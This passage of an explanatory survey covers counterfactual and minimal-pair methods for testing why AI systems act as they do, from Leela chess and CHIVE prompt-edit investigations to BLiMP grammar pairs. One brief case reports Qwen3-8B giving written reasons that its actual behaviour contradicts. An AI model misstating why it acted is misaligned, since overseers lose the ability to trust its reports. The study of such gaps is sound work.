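The fifth move's destination affected Leela's choice in most groups. The effect was strongest when the previous two moves had landed on the same square, as happens when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The seventh move had a small effect, and a probe for its destination did little better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz reports that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but this is the limit of what the tests could detect.

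Jenner and colleagues had tested only whether Leela looks ahead along one line of play. Cruz also asked whether it considers alternatives. This required puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and an altered board suitable for testing both. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these and several other conditions.

In these puzzles, replacing the activations for the destination square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if Leela compares where the two lines lead, but it would be harder to explain if Leela evaluated each first move only by how it looks on the current board.

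A probe could predict where the opponent's moves would land, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice. Leela may not use this information, or it may use it indirectly in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

Cruz could not determine whether Leela plans or has learned sophisticated patterns that cover several moves. One suggestion is to test similar networks on positions absent from their training data, or on chess with slightly different rules.

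### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so they couldn't see whether looking ahead always determines its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined some of Leela's failures using the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

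They found many puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not, and called these "forgotten" puzzles. Using the same criteria for difficulty as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. For a puzzle to count as forgotten, Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, so it would probably have completed the solution if someone had played the first move for it.

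Sandmann and colleagues generated altered boards by the same method and repeated the earlier tests. The third move's destination was again unusually important in the middle layers, though the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In over 10% of puzzles, removing the single link from the third move's destination to the first move's again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5.

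In one forgotten puzzle, removing that link reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Looking ahead clearly influenced the probabilities, but Leela would have played a different move with or without the link. A feature can therefore influence an agent without deciding what it does. Someone who recorded only whether Leela played the correct move would have seen no difference and might have concluded that Leela had not detected the solution at all.

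Leela didn't play the move its look-ahead favoured in any of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, so someone who had studied only the solved puzzles might make the opposite mistake and predict that it always does. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own estimate of who will win was also more favourable after the correct move than after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues think that a preference for safe play overrides the solution. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. They also measured how the moves favoured at each layer would affect features such as the safety of the player's king. Early and middle layers favoured more aggressive moves, while later layers put more weight on safety.

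To test this explanation, they steered the network by adding a fixed set of values to its activations, chosen to make Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Steering at layer 13, just before the correct moves tend to disappear, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

They had chosen the strength of the steering on a separate collection of 10,000 ordinary puzzles. On those puzzles, the steering raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, much more than random changes of the same kind did. Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Puzzles reward bold moves more often than normal games do, so the same steering might make Leela play worse in general.

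The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in this collection that Leela had failed at every layer, so it does more than uncover solutions that later layers had suppressed. It may also make Leela favour aggressive moves, which are often correct in puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that the 71.7% were all lost because of caution alone. The researchers have not identified exactly how the network produces this caution.

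Leela's training targets do not seem to have favored the cautious moves. The network learns to match the results of a tree search, and when the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The team suggests that Leela learned a general caution that suits most positions and applies it in rare ones where it is wrong. The complete engine can still find the correct move if its tree search is switched on and has enough time.

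Board edits could also test this explanation. The search would start from a forgotten puzzle, with the winning move as the foil, and look for the smallest edit that makes Leela play that move. If caution is responsible, many of these edits should remove a threat to Leela's king while leaving the winning line unchanged. The existing searches look for edits that make a good move fail, so they are better at showing what supports the move than what prevents Leela from choosing it.

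## What happens when the agent is a language model?

The search over chess positions could try every permitted edit because a board allows only a few hundred. A prompt allows too many edits to try them all, since a tester can delete, reword, reorder or add anything, and even a single idea, such as making a request sound more urgent, can be carried out in many ways. The agent's actions in two states are also harder to compare, because each action is a passage of text and the model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt rarely match.

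Testers therefore need a question they can ask about every response, and enough runs to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) illustrate this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* with GPT-2, an early language model. They asked it 100 times for a "horrible short story about a dog" and scored how positive or negative each story was. Most were negative, but some were positive. When they removed "horrible" and ran the new prompt 100 times, the average score rose from below zero to above it. The model still wrote a good number of negative stories, so someone who wanted to almost eliminate them would need a different edit, and might not find one.

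The number of runs limits how small an effect a tester can detect. A rate near 50% measured over 30 runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13. A change of 10 points could easily be chance, while a change of 50 points almost certainly isn't.

### CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues call their automated method CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

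1. Sample. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
3. Investigate. The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and sees how the behaviour rate changes. It does this 5 to 15 times. A separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
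4. Verify. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. For the evaluation data, the team kept investigations that scored at least 8.

The investigator can't change the question once the experiments begin, so it can't redefine the behaviour to fit its results.

In CHIVE, the investigator guesses at a cause and edits the prompt to test the guess, as a human experimenter would. It doesn't try edits systematically or look for the smallest one, so a cause it never thinks of goes untested. Karvonen and colleagues expect this to be a rare problem, because a strong model should reach a roughly correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses. As a check, they described four odd behaviours whose causes other researchers had reported, and asked two Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, each model named the reported cause among its first three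 guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But a person could state each of these four causes in a sentence, so the check gives little evidence about causes like "brightness in the red channel", which people have no ready name for.

### One investigation in detail

The misdescribed function from the first section, called randomNum, takes two inputs, "max" and "min". It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually described each step correctly and then said that the result would be between 2 and 9. The investigator tried these edits:

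| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename both inputs, to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each input does | 73% |
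| Ask the model to find bugs in the function | 43% |

Renaming both inputs shows that the names matter, but not which name or why. Renaming only one nearly removes the error too, so the model seems to make the mistake often only when both names are present. The result for "upper" and "lower" suggests that it responds to what the names mean and not just to the words themselves. The model also makes the error without the rest of the script, which rules out the surrounding code as the main cause.

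The investigator's written explanation is less reliable than the table. It counts the bug request as evidence against the idea that the model was ignoring a bug to be helpful, but the request halved the error rate, so what the user asks for also matters. Because of discrepancies like this, Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as ground truth.

They instead turn the experiments into claims that are easy to check. Each claim states that an edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. Using the thresholds described earlier, they label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by more than 50 points and false if it changed the rate by less than 15, and they discard the rest. The claim about renaming both inputs is true, with a change of 83 points. A claim about the explanatory comment would be false, at about 14 points, and one about the bug request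 would be discarded. The false claims are all plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

Three filters then remove claims that would make a poor test. Language models judge whether the proposed cause is concrete and whether the edit changed only one thing. An agent also repeats each edit from a written description to see if the result holds. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The first filter, together with balancing true and false claims, cut these to 1,637, and the other two left 1,294. The remaining claims therefore favour behaviours with a clear cause. More capable models produced fewer of them, so this kind of investigation might become harder as models improve.

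A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator and judge, excluding the cost of running the model under study. A lighter version, with fewer edits and 10 responses instead of 30, costs about $0.90. The team ran the lighter version 28,330 times for about $26,000.

Such experiments can also contradict the reasons a model gives. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

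### Predicting the result of an edit

If researchers could read a model's reasons from its activations, they might be able to predict the effect of an edit without running it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with three tools: an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that researchers have labelled. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Claude could consult one of the tools up to five times, or none.

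None of the tools improved the predictions. The team scored predictions by how often they gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools didn't improve GPT-5.5's score either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

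The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, the team found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The output could also be misleading. For example, when a user asked what goals people set when they stream on Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

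The team let the predictors read activations but not patch them or change the prompt, since either would come close to running the experiment itself. Researchers use these tools mostly where no clean experiment is available, for example to ask whether a model knew it was concealing something. Karvonen and colleagues note that such findings often imply a counterfactual. For example, "The model thought it had permission" is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment supports them.

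Training worked better. The team trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new investigations, including ones with prompts from a different source. They also improved on a standard test unlike any of the training examples. In this test, a user hints at an answer and the model must say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. When the hint was the user's own opinion about a personal dispute, the untrained Qwen3-8B said yes every time. After training, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer and 9% of those where it had not.

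Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models' success at predicting themselves therefore doesn't mean that they learned to observe their own reasons. The trained models performed about as well as Opus, which only read the transcripts. When the models were trained to write full explanations, the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

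### Masking parts of the prompt

Goethals and colleagues search more systematically than CHIVE, but over a narrower set of edits. They run the original prompt several times, score the responses with a classifier, and combine the scores into one number, such as the average sentiment or the share of toxic responses. They then replace each word in turn with underscores and repeat the process. If masking a word brings the number below a chosen threshold, that word counts as an explanation. The search then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest combinations, and stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. For long prompts, it masks whole sentences instead of words.

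In one study, two small language models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story as left, centre or right. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", the model OLMo wrote a right-leaning story in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" with underscores reduced this to 0 of 10, which seems to make sense. But masking "to" reduced it to 1 of 10, though that word can hardly carry a political message. Underscores in the middle of a headline may make the model write a different kind of text, in which case the mask is a confound. Across all the headlines, the search found an average of 4.77 explanations for OLMo out of a maximum of five, and nearly all were single words. With only ten runs per edit, chance could also have a large effect on the results.

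The follow-up tests are better evidence. The team found 100 new headlines containing many of the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to how common they were. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for random ones. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the rate from 49.8% to 31.4%. The subject of each headline stayed the same, so the wording seems to matter.

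Replacing other words in the same headlines would have been a useful comparison. A separate study of story prompts made this kind of comparison, with a less impressive result. The original prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences the search had identified lowered it to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement came from paraphrasing anything at all.

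### Asking the model for its own edit

If a language model could name the smallest edit that would change its answer, it would save a lot of searching. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using problems small enough to check completely. In one, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked it about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to edit each case so that its answer would flip, and tried the edited case in a new conversation.

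The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024 or 2025. OpenAI's o3 gave typical results. When asked for any edit that would flip the answer, o3 always gave one that worked. When asked for the smallest such edit, only about 40% of its edits flipped the answer. The table shows how far the successful edits went beyond the nearest flip, as a share of the largest possible distance, and how often o3 found the nearest flip exactly.

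| What o3 predicted | Any edit: excess distance | Any edit: nearest flip found | Smallest edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: nearest flip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 4% | 2% | 26% |
| House price | 42% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

When not asked for small edits, o3 often made extreme ones. To make a house worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That edit would change almost anyone's answer, so we learn very little about o3 from seeing it change o3's. Most of the small edits are wrong, although they look more informative.

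A likely reason for the failures is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B treated the task as a question about some other system. Telling it to predict its own behaviour raised the share of successful edits only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic can't explain the failures, because o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. Unstable answers can't explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for another model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed every time.

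Larger models are better at editing ordinary text so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer in 4% of cases and the largest in 89%. Across both tasks, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to this rate.

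This conflicts with the earlier results less than it seems to. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, but they couldn't know the closest edit that would have flipped the answer. In an example from their instructions, a model turns "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The answer flips, but we can't tell which of the changes was needed.

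Asking each model to list the words behind its answer before editing them usually made the edits match more closely the words that human annotators had marked as important. But compared with the basic instructions, these edits flipped the answer more often in only 11 of 20 settings and less often in the other 9. People might therefore find them more convincing even if they are no better as evidence about the model. A self-written edit is still a useful candidate, because one more run shows whether it flips the answer, and a search can then undo parts of it to find out which ones matter.

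### Agents that take many steps

A language model that browses websites or writes software acts many times, and each action changes what it sees next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the available actions and told the model to choose one. The model invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions instead of choosing from the list. For example, when it had to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed.

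To find out why, the researchers wanted pairs of states in which the agent chose a valid action in one and invented an action in the other. They took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list, and ran the agent again. It invented an action in only 38% of cases and chose another action from the list in the rest. The missing action therefore doesn't fully explain why the agent invents actions, and most of these edits didn't produce the pairs the researchers needed.

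The runs also separated quickly. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time. The word overlap between the two pages it had reached was 0.52, where 1 means they contain the same words. Once the runs have separated, a difference in behaviour could come from the original edit or from any difference that followed it. Activation patching also becomes hard to interpret, because the two runs no longer have matching parts to swap. The first step is still a fair comparison, since the agent sees the same page, task and history in both runs.

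Removing information from one place may not be enough, either. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of the action list. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, so it could recover the element's name from the record of its past actions in the prompt. This is overdetermination again, since either source was enough.

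The researchers could correct many of the errors without fully explaining them. They found a direction in the model's activations that separated invented actions from valid ones, and pushed the activations towards the valid side. This fixed 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But when they changed only the format of the action list, the same push fixed 58%.

Replaying a recorded run reduces some of these problems. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search for documents, deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps everything before that point identical, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this for every document and every search to find which documents changed what the agent did later. The study attributes every later difference to the deleted document. That is safe if the agent always continues in the same way from the same point,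 but an agent that acts partly at random might have acted differently even with the document left in.

When an agent is rerun from an edited step, it makes every later random choice again, so a change in the outcome may not come from the edit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats this as a confound. Its method continues the run many times and compares the whole range of outcomes, with confidence intervals. It can also divide credit among steps that matter only in combination, which testing one step at a time would miss.

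### Holding chance fixed

Another remedy is to reuse the same random numbers in both runs. A language model can choose its next token by adding a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the intended probability. Someone who saves these numbers can reuse them when running an edited prompt.

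Suppose an agent steps right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51 and −0.92. Adding random numbers of 0.2 for right and 0.9 for left gives totals of −0.31 and −0.02, so the agent steps left, which has the higher total. If an edit to the prompt raises the probability of stepping right to 0.7, the same random numbers give totals of −0.16 and −0.30, and the agent steps right. The edit caused this change, because without it the agent would have stepped left again. With new random numbers for each run, two runs of the original prompt would differ 48% of the time.

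Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, apply this to an agent that sets up a mobile phone network from written instructions. After seeing the result, an operator might wonder what would have happened with a different instruction. The researchers can save the agent's random numbers, but the result also depends on chance conditions in the phone network, such as how much traffic arrived, which nobody recorded. They train a neural network to estimate those conditions from what happened, then run the new instruction in a simulator using the estimates.

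In their test, the "real" network was itself a detailed simulation, so they could find the true answer by running it again with the same random seed. Over 100 examples, their method predicted the network's speed with an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the new instruction on the detailed network with fresh random numbers. Their method was more accurate, despite using a simpler simulator, because it kept the conditions of the original run.

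Running both prompts in a pair with the same random numbers shows whether the edit changes the action in that particular run. It doesn't replace measuring a behaviour rate, since an edit might change the action under one set of random numbers and not under another. A tester can do both by running the two prompts with each of 30 sets of random numbers. The matching is looser for long responses, because once one token differs, the later random numbers apply to different text.

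### What would have gone better?

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, hold chance fixed to ask which past decisions should have been different. Their main example is a doctor who chooses a patient's treatment over many steps in intensive care. They describe the patient's next state as

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, u_t),

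where s_t is the present state, a_t is the treatment, and u_t stands for everything else that affected the patient. They assume that for any given state and treatment, each value of u_t leads to a different next state. They can then work backwards from what happened to find u_t, and use the same value to calculate what another treatment would have done.

For instance, suppose each dose of a drug lowers a patient's severity score by 2, and other influences add u_t to it. A patient with a score of 10 receives one dose and gets worse, reaching 11. The dose alone would have lowered the score to 8, so u_t is 3. With two doses and the same u_t, the patient's score would have been 10 − 4 + 3 = 9.

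The search looks for the sequence of treatments that would have given the best total result while changing at most k of the original decisions. With 12 decisions and 25 possible treatments at each, there are about 3 million ways to change exactly three. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. They use A*, which builds sequences step by step and always extends the one that could still turn out best. This requires an optimistic estimate of the remaining reward, which they can calculate by assuming that similar patients who receive the same treatment under the same conditions will develop similarly. If the search finishes, it is guaranteed to return the best sequence.

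The answer depends on how good the model of the patient is. The method assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Even with unlimited data, two models can predict ordinary outcomes equally well but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular patient. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez avoid the second problem in their experiments by using a narrower class of models, where they prove it can't occur.

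As with the search for better insulin doses, finding a better sequence of actions doesn't show what caused the original ones. Suppose the corridor agent steps right three times while the coin lies to its left. The search would find that stepping left would have earned more reward. It would find this whether the agent was heading for the wall or always stepped right, because it replaces the agent's actions without running its policy.

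Farzaneh and colleagues come closer to showing what drives a choice, because their agent reads the new instruction and chooses new settings. But they mainly compare how the network performs afterwards, and two instructions could lead the agent to choose different settings that give the same speed. To learn what the agent responds to, a tester could use the first part of their method, with the saved random numbers, and compare the chosen settings before the simulator runs.

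## What do hand-written minimal pairs control that searched pairs may not?

Masking a word in a prompt removes the word, but it also leaves a row of underscores that could change the response. Linguists have long avoided this kind of problem by building pairs that differ only in the thing they want to test. A minimal pair is two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat", which show that English uses the difference between b and p to distinguish words. Drawing out the vowel in "sit" doesn't produce a new word, so English doesn't use that difference in the same way. In the mid-twentieth century, linguists used such comparisons to work out which differences in sound distinguished words in languages they did not know.

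### The keys to the cabinet

The same method works for grammar. "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty" have the same length, nouns and intended meaning, and differ only in the verb's number (singular or plural). If a language model gives the first sentence a higher probability, length and subject matter can't be the reason.

The word "cabinet" helps distinguish a model that correctly makes the verb agree with its subject, "keys", from one that matches the verb to the nearest noun. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it can draw the verb into the wrong form. People make this mistake too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes an experiment in which speakers who had to continue "the key to the cabinets" often said "are". One explanation, described in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects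 of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026), is that "are" makes a reader search memory for a plural subject, which "cabinets" partly matches.

| Opening | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest noun | Plural after several nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are |

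The third row alone can't rule out a model that predicts a plural verb whenever a sentence has several nouns. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore used all four combinations. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-2 makes verbs agree more easily with plural subjects than with singular ones, so it matters in practice which kind of subject a test uses. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts an item as a success only if the model gets both "The farmer near the clerks knows" and "The farmers near the clerk know" right.

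A model that matched the verb to the first noun would still pass all four rows of the table. To detect this, a tester needs a different construction, such as Marvin and Linzen's sentence about bankers who knew that an officer smiles, where the first noun is plural and the subject of "smiles" is singular.

### BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 67 grammatical contrasts in English, with 1,000 pairs for each. For each contrast, linguists wrote a template that sets the order of the phrases. A program then filled the template from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, using labels that record, for example, whether a noun is plural or a verb takes an object. The two sentences in a pair contain the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one item or in word order.

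To score a model, the tester computes the log probability of each sentence,

log P(s) = Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t. The model is right about a pair if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Nobody has to ask the model about grammar or train it to answer.

To check the pairs, 20 people judged five for each contrast. Their majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and a simple model that counts five-word sequences scored 61.2%. On subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 did 22 points worse with an attractor.

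Some BLiMP pairs control for less than the cabinet pair does. "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" test whether a model knows that "boast" doesn't normally take a person as its object, but the two verbs also differ in meaning and in how common they are. Scoring whole sentences may add another confound. "The cats are numerous" could score higher than "The cats is numerous" just because "are numerous" is the more common phrase. Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence scoring with a method that uses only the probability of the verb after the shared opening. The two methods gave similar results on average but differed on some contrasts.

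### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ten existing datasets for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. A model can do well on a dataset by learning shortcuts that happen to work on both the training and test items. Experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, made small edits to test items so that the correct answer changed. Each edited item lies just across the decision boundary from its original, where the decision boundary is the line between inputs with different correct answers.

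For example, in "We ate spaghetti with forks" the last two words describe the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. A parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate, has to treat the two sentences differently.

Models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the original tests. The parser got both members of a pair right only 17.3% of the time. Guessing between the two plausible readings would get both right about 25% of the time, so the parser seems to have stuck to one reading whatever followed "with". On the four datasets where the researchers also tested themselves, people scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so extra difficulty can't explain most of the drop in the models' scores.

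Gardner and colleagues chose not to look at a model's answers while writing the edits, because using them would tailor the test to that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place, but a success could mean that the experts missed the edits that would have exposed a mistake.

### Rare words and unlikely meanings

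Researchers still use BLiMP. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used it, along with newer sets of pairs in Chinese, Russian and other languages, to test seven language models. Much of the recent work is about whether something other than grammar determines how models do on the pairs.

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because few people would want to say it. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show why a well-matched pair avoids this problem. If m is the message that both sentences express, then roughly

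log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m),

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A,

where ε is the small chance of a grammatical slip, and A allows for the number of possible slips and for other messages that could have led to the same wrong sentence. They treat A as constant. When we subtract one line from the other, P(m) disappears and only the cost of the error remains. If the sentences express different messages, the difference between the messages' probabilities stays in the result and can outweigh the grammar.

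Hu and colleagues expect no probability threshold to separate all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones, since a grammatical sentence about something unusual can be less probable than a common message with an error in it. The derivation thus answers critics who argued that such a threshold should exist if probability reveals grammar. When Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from several datasets, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. On matched pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. The two tests did not use exactly the same sentences, so the gap is only a rough measure of what matching adds.

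Word frequency is harder to remove. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) found that BERT, an early language model, generally applied the agreement rule but did worse when one form of a verb had been much more common than the other in training. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP contrasts at three levels of word frequency. The rarest words occur less than about once in six million words of ordinary text. Sentences with these words were much less probable, but the accuracy of seven models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the most common and the rarest words.

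Some losses were much larger than the average, including a 14.1-point drop in accuracy on one set of passive sentences. A typical pair is "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced". To reject the second, the model must have learned that "flounce" doesn't take an object. Accuracy on agreement, which shows in the form of the words, hardly fell. White and Arase conclude that rare words mainly reduce accuracy where the rule depends on knowing the particular word.

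Some of the decline comes from flawed test items. Three native speakers judged a sample from the sets where models' scores had declined. They could not decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with the rarest. Keeping only pairs where at least two speakers chose the intended answer reduced the decline from 6.7 points to 4.2.

Which behaviour a tester measures can matter more than the wording of the sentences. The instruction-trained version of Gemma-4-31B scored 58.9% when White and Arase compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences, and 88.3% when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable and compared how strongly it favoured "Yes". A tester who used only the probabilities would conclude that the model knew little grammar.

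Invented words are another way to rule out familiar word combinations. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses 2,800 agreement pairs with up to three attractors, then replaces the subject with "wug" or "wugs". Because these nouns are so rare, a model can't have learned which verbs usually follow them.

### Templates and context

A template produces thousands of sentences with nearly the same structure. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, wrote a simple rule for each BLiMP contrast, based on cues like word position and word endings. The rules averaged 84.35% accuracy, slightly better than GPT-2. In all six sets on subject–verb agreement, the subject is the first noun in the sentence, so a model could pass them without identifying subjects.

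This shows that shortcuts exist but not that models use them. The researchers had seen the contrasts when they wrote the rules, and they do not claim that language models contain anything similar. However, *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models' agreement errors depend on which nouns are combined, which may point to specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule.

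Templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the oddness cancels out. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt this, because an implausible meaning might interact with the grammar. They recommend a collection of 519 sentence types from linguistics publications, each with eight plausible, hand-written examples. This collection is more varied, but it loses some of the control that makes a pair useful. Hu and colleagues found that some of the published pairs were barely matched. One sets a grammatical sentence about falling apples against an ungrammatical one about a submarine.

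The text before a pair can reverse the result. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) placed the same passage in front of both sentences of a pair. Passages from Wikipedia made almost no difference. Grammatical sentences from the same BLiMP set as the pair raised accuracy by up to 20 points. Ungrammatical ones lowered it by more than 70 points for OPT 6.7B, the largest model tested, which then chose the ungrammatical sentence far more often than chance.

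Sinha and colleagues don't regard this as evidence that the model lacks grammar. To continue a series of similar errors, the model has to detect what they have in common. But testing the pair alone doesn't show how the model will use that knowledge, so testers need to repeat the test in several contexts.

### Testing for a chosen idea in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) applies tests of this kind, which come from language research, to a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join two opposite edges. Beginners learn a pattern called a bridge, in which two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

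To test the bridge, the researchers put one at a random position on a board, joined its ends to the player's edges, built the opponent's chain up to it, and added random pieces to make the position legal. The opponent then fills one of the bridge's two empty cells. AlphaZero wins if it fills the other and loses otherwise. The researchers made 100 boards like this for each pattern, and by the end of training AlphaZero could use all the connecting patterns to win.

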